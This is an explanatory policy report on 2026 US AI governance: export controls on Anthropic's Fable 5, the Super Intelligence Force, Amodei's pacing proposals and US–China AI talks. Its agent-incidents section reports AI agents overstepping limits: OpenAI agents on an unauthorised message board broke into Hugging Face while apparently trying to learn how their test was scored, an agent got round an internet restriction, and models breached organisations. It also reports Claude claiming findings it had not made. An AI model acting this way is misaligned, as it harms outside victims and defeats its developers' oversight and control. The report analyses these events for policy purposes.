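Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company about a new licence requirement. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to China, as Just Security pointed out. Officials can send them quickly, without first writing a general rule or holding a public consultation.

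Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to every foreign national, including citizens of American allies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this "without precedent".

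It is also doubtful whether anything had been exported. People use Fable 5 by sending text to Anthropic's computers and getting text back, and they never receive a copy of the model. Mayer Brown found three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS had advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The same doubt applies to BIS's November rule on rented chips.

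The department's best argument might be that if a competitor can rebuild much of a model from its answers, a process called distillation, then giving someone access is a little like handing over the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, finds this argument weak because the export rules already deal with a similar case. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs, though this is slow and difficult. The rules do not treat showing the machine version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model an export.

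An American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. A week later Lutnick lifted the controls, which removed the company's most urgent reason for suing.

Apart from the question of its legality, a licence requirement based on nationality suits the problem badly, because anyone who knows a way past Fable 5's safeguards can use it. The letter required a licence for a Canadian engineer repairing hospital software but not for an American criminal. The ban protected American networks from Americans only because Anthropic could not tell its American customers from its foreign ones and shut everyone out. Officials who wanted to limit a dangerous capability would have asked what a user could do with the model and how well the company watched for abuse, as they did in the talks that followed.

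Lutnick's choice of tool fits the establishment's habit of looking abroad for hostile intent. Anthropic had no such intent, so he cited foreign intelligence services. That let him act within hours, but his stated reason concerned China and Russia, while the immediate fault was in an American company's safeguards. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear law, but Congress has not passed one. An official who believed Fable 5 was dangerous therefore had few other ways to stop it.

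### Foreign users of Claude

Lutnick's fear of foreign intelligence services had some basis. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers presented the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of it and that people stepped in for only a few important decisions. A small number of the break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes claimed to have found things it had not.

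This happened months before Mythos, with a less capable model that Anthropic already refused to sell in China. The attribution to Beijing is based on Anthropic's own records, most of which outsiders cannot check. The same is true of its other accounts of misuse, including a September 2026 report. But the basic facts are credible, because Anthropic had little to gain from announcing that spies had used its product, apart from some credit for catching them.

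The 2025 campaign supports Lutnick's judgement about who might want Mythos more than it supports his remedy. The hackers got around a ban on Chinese users by concealing who they were. A spy could evade a licence requirement for foreigners in the same way, by posing as an American. Switching the model off for everyone would stop the spy, and monitoring customers' activity might too. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign through such monitoring and could then close the accounts, which the developer of an open-weight model could not have done.

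Anthropic applied this reasoning when it launched Fable 5, keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate abuse. Some customers disliked the policy. A government that mainly feared foreign spies could have required such monitoring and checked how well it worked. The monitoring would also catch American criminals.

### The review scheme after June

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August, and the White House invited companies to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials have not published the framework. Conner (2026) noted in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. He called the result "de facto" licensing. A company can still decline to take part, but after June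 it knows that Lutnick can send another letter.

Two House members, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, introduced a bill on 10 November to make reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to their models before release and again after major changes. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether a model could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons or serious cyber threats. Developers could generally release a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. They could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. The deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but it makes the review depend on whether the government has enough testers.

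The civilian testers are short of money and staff. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By November it had a new name containing "super intelligence", no permanent director and no recent publications. Two former officials said that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will lead to softer findings, while others think it could bring CAISI more influence and money, but neither view can be confirmed without published results.

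### Whether the limits help Chinese open models

The usual objection to such limits is that they drive customers to China. An engineer in Europe who lost Fable 5 overnight could download a Chinese open-weight model that no government could take away. Anthropic's own tests found that Kimi K2.7, which remained freely available throughout, could do everything in the Amazon report. The June controls therefore didn't keep that particular help from anyone who knew where else to look, and they took a useful tool from people defending networks.

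Little evidence yet shows that customers moved for this reason. The American companies that House investigators questioned gave cost and flexibility as their reasons for using Chinese models. Eighteen days is also too short for a large company to replace a model built into its products. The effect may last longer among allies, who have learned that Washington can interrupt their access to American models without notice. That could help European developers as much as Chinese ones.

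Supporters of limits can reply that customers who lose access to the most capable models have no equal substitute, at least for a while. Zhipu, for example, seems to have needed about five months to match Mythos Preview at building attacks. If banks and power companies use that time to repair their systems, a restricted release helps them even though China eventually catches up. Brian Mast makes the same argument for a lead of only six days. This argument supports Anthropic's original decision to give Mythos Preview to selected partners better than it supports withdrawing Fable 5, which by the company's account offered attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

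Keeping a model from the public may also slow Chinese developers, if they depend on distilling American models as much as US officials say. In their September advisory, the agencies accused Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, of distilling Fable 5 and other models, but they have not shown how much Moonshot gained. If the allegation is true, Fable 5's general availability may have helped a Chinese developer more than its brief withdrawal did.

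## The 2026 agent incidents and the Super Intelligence Force

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 because he feared that foreign spies would use them. That spring and summer, American models broke into other organisations' computers without any spy or criminal directing them. The models were running as agents, so they could use software tools and work through long tasks without a person approving each step. Their developers were testing or training them in the cases the developers have explained most fully.

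### The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents

In the largest incident, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, published an independent investigation in late August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

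The attack was at least a partial loss of control. The agents were acting against OpenAI's intentions, and the company could not stop them during the week it took to realise that they were its own. But it was able to act once it knew.

If METR is right about the agents' aim, they were not trying to harm Hugging Face, so an intelligence analyst who rates threats by capability and intent would have little to report. Criminal law has a similar gap, because the main federal computer-crime statute mostly punishes intentional break-ins, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended this one.

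OpenAI's systems had reached real targets before. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a May incident at RubyGems, a library of shared code, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal, both of which became known only later. European law already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident and has not said whether it reported the Australian one. LawAI attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the reporting requirement covers. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI also disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

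On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used only internally, and the breaches went back to April. In one breach, malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, and in October it emerged that one of its test models had submitted visa applications.

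Most of this information comes from the companies. A developer that investigates itself and publishes the results will look more dangerous than one that does neither, so these cases can't show that OpenAI and Anthropic run riskier systems than their competitors. The Hugging Face attack is the best documented, since it had an outside victim and an outside investigator.

### What the companies paused

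OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. The pause covered models that OpenAI was preparing for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. Within days it had also suspended other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India attributed the suspension to the chatbot episode, while the Associated Press linked it to the probing of government sites.

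OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic halted cyber tests that involved outside systems and paused its riskier model-training settings for several weeks. It later postponed the first and largest stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company wanted to protect the model's parameters better and improve its alignment, or how closely its behaviour follows its developer's intentions. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of several dozen already moved, and says it will wait longer if the improvements are not ready in January. Dario Amodei denied that a security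 incident had caused the delay.

Neither company stopped selling new models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and both companies said they meant to slow down rather than stop, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news article. Before its November stock market listing, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Now that it has public shareholders, the company may find it harder to sustain a pause that depends on its own judgement.

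### Calls to slow down

In July, a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked for slower development. Amodei borrowed the phrase for his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI was starting to improve AI across the industry, and proposed three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them. Second, companies would coordinate the pace of progress with one another. Third, governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the third would achieve little without China.

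Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, which suggests he trusts each company to decide for itself. President Trump rejected AI guardrails, writing that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

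Amodei published a sequel on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. He considers a complete halt neither practical nor desirable, but wants Congress to write five rules into law:

1. Developers assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and they publish serious incidents.
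2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and officials can block release, training or internal use if the danger is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators get nearly the same access as employees.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. Officials can stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards have not kept up with its abilities.

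The parts about internal use matter most for the 2026 incidents. Trump's June order on voluntary reviews lets the government examine some models before release, but the Hugging Face attack happened during a developer's own testing. A review just before release would come too late to prevent such an attack.

The fourth rule concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors without people. Researchers fear that this would make it easier for people to lose control of AI. Anthropic plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days, during which it will still use new models for safety and security research. Amodei is asking for a law that would make everyone wait much longer than his company is willing to try alone, which is understandable for a company with competitors.

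Amodei wants Washington to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres over the internet, and do more against distillation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that these measures would preserve the American lead and so give developers room to work more carefully. Trump has used the same fear, that China will close the gap, to argue for lighter rules. In May he gave it as his reason for refusing to sign an early draft of the June order, one that allowed longer reviews. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he wanted nothing to get in the way, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

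Amodei would give up part of the American lead over China for safety, while Trump wants to keep all of it. Amodei's plan works only if the controls slow China down and American companies use the extra time to proceed carefully.

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the sequel met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Not all the critics think Amodei asks too much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Anthropic hopes its good practices will spread to other companies, but Mowshowitz points out that it also pushes them to develop AI faster.

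### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* names the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them.

The companies promised to set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do and how they behave. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, they also promised to form internal teams to run these controls, to work with independent auditors, and to have an independent committee supervise the teams. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the next day that these commitments are voluntary. Trump has called the accord "morally binding"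 and described it as industry self-regulation.

The promises address the right problem, because a company that monitored its agents properly would have noticed 1,200 of them using an unauthorised message board. But the accord may not make companies do this, since it seems to have no legal force. A false public claim to be complying might still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a listed company must not mislead its investors. A company that openly abandoned its promises would run much less risk.

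### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Silicon Valley and Congress were both surprised, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, which relays POLITICO's account of the charter. There are three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC.
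- Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic.
- Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, and used to be managing partner of Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm.

Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, as are officials from the NSA and the health department. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside advisers.

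In his announcement, Trump put American leadership in AI first among the Force's purposes and the interests of Americans second. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the Force would also deal with consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies on the government's behalf. The charter focuses more on danger. It requires the Force to find ways for government and business to prepare for "threats to the homeland and the American people", in N1's translation, and singles out biological weapons and the water supply. The Force must also write a report for Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on cyber security, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation.

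According to Hindustan Times reports on its charter, the Force is also to consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their safeguards. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident under the European law, which suggests that an American law would need a clear definition of an incident that covers those caused by a company's own agents.

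The Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day term that runs to about 12 February 2027. Wiles can extend the term or give the work to another agency. The members also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the three areas of risk the report will cover: cyber security and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The third area is the closest the government has come to commissioning a study of the summer's incidents.

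The Force had already warned the companies that week that "delayed notification" and failure to take responsibility would "not be tolerated". Its first case, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), was the Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, and without them it is unclear what penalty a company would face for reporting late.

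Michael is responsible for building the system through which laboratories give early warning of breaches and other problems. After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic may hesitate to report its own failures to him. A legal duty to report would help, as would a guarantee that the Pentagon could not use the reports in its contract disputes.

### The federal inquiries

Ferguson's agency, the FTC, has more power over the companies than the Force has, because it can demand documents from them and take them to court. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Ferguson now has to help persuade the same companies to keep voluntary promises while his staff investigate them. He might use the investigation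 as leverage, or he might go easier on companies whose cooperation the White House wants.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an inquiry in September into OpenAI's part in the breach. Such an inquiry can publish facts that a task force reporting to the president might keep private, but it cannot impose penalties.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It will coordinate the department's AI cases, recommend enforcement priorities, and be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the memorandum behind it refers to misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations and people or companies "engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct". A developer whose agents escape from a test does not fit this description easily, because nobody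 has misused the agents. The department's lawyers will also advise on proposals that encourage innovation "without burdensome regulation".

### What the Force had done by December

On 3 December members of the Force met the six signatories and agreed on dates for their promises. The White House statement appears in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
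|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

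Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still described the accord as nonbinding. But the deadlines are an improvement, because an outsider can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor is effective. The companies are to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Because those standards are internal, each company may be writing its own, and an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met weak standards.

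The statement also relayed the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", so the Force already speaks for the government on specific dangers from American models. As of early December, it had held meetings, commissioned a report, warned the companies and agreed on dates with them. It had not yet issued its own report, and compliance with its requests was still voluntary.

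### What the November elections changed

In the midterm elections, Democrats won control of the House and Senate starting in January. AI bills had mostly stalled because Republicans had followed Trump in doing little to regulate the technology. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders have called for a law on AI's dangers and could now pass one. One observer quoted in the article read the results as a sign that voters were "unhappy about AI".

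The change is more likely to produce hearings than laws. Democratic chairs will decide which bills the committees consider and can summon witnesses, including members of the Force. They will also partly decide the future of Hawley's inquiry. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who has ruled out federal regulation of AI, can veto any that pass. Amodei's five rules and Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's bill for compulsory reviews will at least get more attention. Democrats would also have to decide whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. Amodei wants federal law to set only a minimum, while the industry's largest election fund wants a single national standard.

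### An intelligence chief in charge of a domestic problem

Clayton's intelligence post makes him an odd choice to deal with American companies' mistakes, because the agencies he oversees mainly watch foreigners. He is well placed to warn a laboratory about spies, as in the alleged bugging of OpenAI's offices, but his agencies have no comparable means of watching what a company's own AI agents do in a test. Intelligence officials also have less reason than a civilian regulator to publish an account of how agents got out of a test, even though other developers could learn from it.

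His earlier career suggests another reason for the choice. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and he expects controls on AI to grow out of dialogue. He says the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out models of risk with the financial industry in this way. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that he may let AI companies set up a body to regulate themselves. Such bodies exist in finance, but they get their power from American law. Most stockbrokers that deal with the public must join one, which can fine or expel them and is supervised by the SEC. A similar body for AI would need a law behind it, because otherwise a company that disliked its decisions could leave.

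Clayton has also said that the risk of not being first is high. If his staff found that a developer should stop training a model for three months, recommending this would conflict with the purpose Trump put first. The charter does not forbid such a recommendation, and it also calls for standards and protection of civil liberties. Still, a body with this purpose will find it easier to recommend better security, which protects the lead, than a delay, which would shorten it.

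Kupor has given the fullest public defence of the Force. He told CNBC on 12 October that the goal was "to make sure that we continue to win" and to do it responsibly, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He said officials would not "just sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves. As he described it, outside auditors would report to company boards, and the government could check the results and enforce the rules. He also said companies already face legal liability if they release products that they cannot control and that do harm. Frances Townsend, who advised President George W. Bush on homeland security, argued in a RealClearPolitics opinion article, *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026), that the Force can strengthen national security.

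The voluntary approach has been quick. The government got promises from six companies while bills were stuck in Congress, and it can revise those promises as the technology changes. Kupor also warned against a general slowdown, saying there was "no magical kill switch" that would make America's adversaries stop too. He is right that an American pause would not bind China, but that is no reason to oppose prompt incident reporting or proper isolation of agents during tests, which would take little time.

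Even a real delay may be tolerable. Most recent estimates put the lead over Chinese developers at four to eight months. If those developers continued at the same pace, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a sixth to a third of that lead, and only for one company.

Democrats in Congress doubt that the Force can do what Kupor describes. Lori Trahan, a representative from Massachusetts, told CNN that it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity, Hindustan Times reported. One White House official can extend the Force or hand it over to another agency, which is consistent with Trahan's criticism. El Cronista found nothing in the announcements that gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord.

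Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public would be in danger if even one company broke its promises. His objection is the hardest for the Force's defenders to answer, because voluntary promises are least likely to restrain the company that most needs restraint. Kupor's checks would partly answer it if the government had the people to carry them out. CAISI's testers are the obvious candidates, but they are short of money and staff.

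## US–China talks on AI

Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force has pointed out that an American pause would not bind China. An agreement with Beijing might. The two governments have discussed AI since 2024, and both now say they want to prevent AI accidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American negotiator, says the biggest risk from AI is China being ahead. He has to treat China both as the main rival and as a partner against dangers that could start in either country's laboratories.

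### From Geneva to Beijing

Officials from the two countries held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry and said the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology. The two sides issued no joint statement. That November, at a summit in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the agreement, but neither explained how the other could check compliance.

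Trump discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said there that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Diplomats and White House staff ran the earlier Geneva meeting, but Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also negotiate over tariffs, lead the new talks. Both men have their leaders' attention, but a trade dispute could now stop the AI talks as well.

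US and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

### The September agreement

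After the state visit, the White House announced a channel for calming serious AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. InfoCom noted that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. On 10 November, Bessent was still saying only that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel.

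The two governments use different names for the talks. The White House said both leaders had agreed to the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and it calls the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Three days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, called them the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Guo also repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, whereas Trump, speaking at the United Nations, had just rejected global control of the technology.

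Specialists disagree about when either side should use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

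Triolo also said that before the channel could work, both governments would need to require their own large AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general requirement of this kind, although the Super Intelligence Force is considering one. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, American officials could not have explained the attack to Beijing until OpenAI understood it and told them.

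### Shenzhen and the session due in November

Bessent set out his hopes for the dialogue in New York on 10 November. He wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing may be difficult because the main American test of models' cyber skills is classified, and the NSA, which has a central role in it, has accused Chinese companies of copying American models. CAISI's published methods would be easier to discuss.

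Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American limits on rented chips took effect. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

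Taken literally, the first commitment would rule out the fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic had refused to support. But the second would still let a drone choose and attack targets by itself once a general had ordered the operation.

The wording of each side's account matters because the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The account does not mention military use. Xi's phrase is broad enough to include weapons, so the account neither contradicts nor confirms what Bessent said. Xinhua also quotes Xi's term as artificial intelligence and Trump's as super intelligence. The 2024 agreement covered far less,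 but both governments had put it in writing.

Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so it can decide and act faster than its opponents. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, so that a person would be involved in the decision without really making it.

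Trump's statements in Shenzhen are hard to reconcile. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he warned regulation could hamper innovation. He also told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimum limits would be good. Asked what he meant by a minimum, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026). In September he had said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, so this was at least a change of tone.

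The leaders thus discussed AI by the November deadline, but whether the dialogue itself met is less certain. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed a session for 27 November. It said Bessent and He had held the first session in September. That fits the White House's reference to a "next" exchange, but other reports described the November talks as the first. It is unclear whether the 27 November session took place or what it produced.

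### Whether China talks because America is ahead

In May Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China were having a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead", which explains why Washington felt able to talk. In June he said that China was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead", according to the article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Bessent is well placed to know his own government's motives, but he offered no evidence in the reported remarks for his claim about Beijing's.

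Chinese officials give other reasons. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone. Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, spoke at the same New York dinner as Bessent and presented cooperation on technology as part of a more stable US–China relationship, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). In July another Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, had credited the leaders' personal diplomacy, Sina reported. These statements don't refute Bessent, because a government that was talking out of weakness would be unlikely to say so.

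Before the current talks began, some people in China, including some with official positions, were worried about losing control of AI for reasons unrelated to American bargaining power. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, joined Chinese and Western colleagues in calling for "red lines" in AI development, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That September a Chinese national standards committee warned in a safety framework that future AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. However, scientists do not set Chinese policy, and a government can publish a framework without acting on it.

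The timing also casts some doubt on Bessent's argument. By most accounts the American lead was wider in early 2024 than it is now, yet the Geneva meeting produced almost nothing, and the two governments have agreed on more since the gap narrowed. In the meantime, the United States changed presidents, the two countries reached a trade truce, and there was a summer of incidents with AI agents, so the comparison can't show that the lead is irrelevant. But it suggests that a larger lead does not reliably produce better talks.

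An American lead in AI may make China more willing to talk but less willing to accept binding limits. A country that is behind might use talks to learn how the leader tests its models, persuade the leader to slow down, or win some relief from export controls, which China complained about at Geneva. But it also has a reason to avoid binding limits, since they could keep it behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates talks on cooperation.

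Bessent also concludes that the United States must stay ahead. On 20 November he called American laboratories "our shield" against foreign AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). A better American model might well help defenders find and repair flaws before a foreign attacker uses them, but it would not protect against an accident caused by the model itself. Dealing with such accidents is one purpose of the incident channel.

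### The case against talking and the replies

Senator Jim Banks and Representative Brian Mast both want to keep China behind in AI. Neither objected to the talks in their reported remarks at the Hudson Institute in June, but their reasoning could be used to argue against them. Banks called the contest "a moral race", and if China is as dangerous as he thinks, Americans should be wary of teaching its developers anything. A test that helps a Chinese company make its model more reliable also makes the model more useful to the Chinese military.

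If even a six-day lead matters, as Mast argues, the incident channel carries a risk. Suppose an American model escaped from a test through a previously unknown flaw. A detailed warning to Beijing would reveal both the flaw and what the model could do, perhaps before American hospitals and power companies had patched their systems. Triolo thinks that the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. They could start by reporting which systems an agent had reached and whether it was still active, without explaining how it got in.

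Supporters argue for talks without claiming that China is friendly. McGuire said talks could help each government understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence in the other, though he thought September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship allows. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that both leaders should hear quickly of any incident affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, when each regarded the other as its main enemy. Bessent said that keeping humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

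A channel is useful only if both sides answer it, and China's record on this is mixed. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled several military contacts, including a working group on avoiding collisions and other unsafe encounters at sea. That group met again in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, and defence officials had discussed crisis communications in Washington earlier that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. AI incidents would be harder to handle than collisions at sea because it would usually be harder to tell who was responsible.

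### What is on the agenda

The dangers that officials have named for discussion are mostly ones that neither country wants, whoever is ahead.

| Danger | Place in the talks, as officials have described them |
|---|---|
| A rival gains the lead | Outside them; Bessent says the competition will continue |
| Misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors | Bessent named the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities as a possible subject |
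| Theft and distillation | Not named for the dialogue; American officials raised distillation at separate talks in July |
| Loss of control | Bessent named uncontrollable agents; Xi called for lasting human control |
| Dependence on private developers | Not named |

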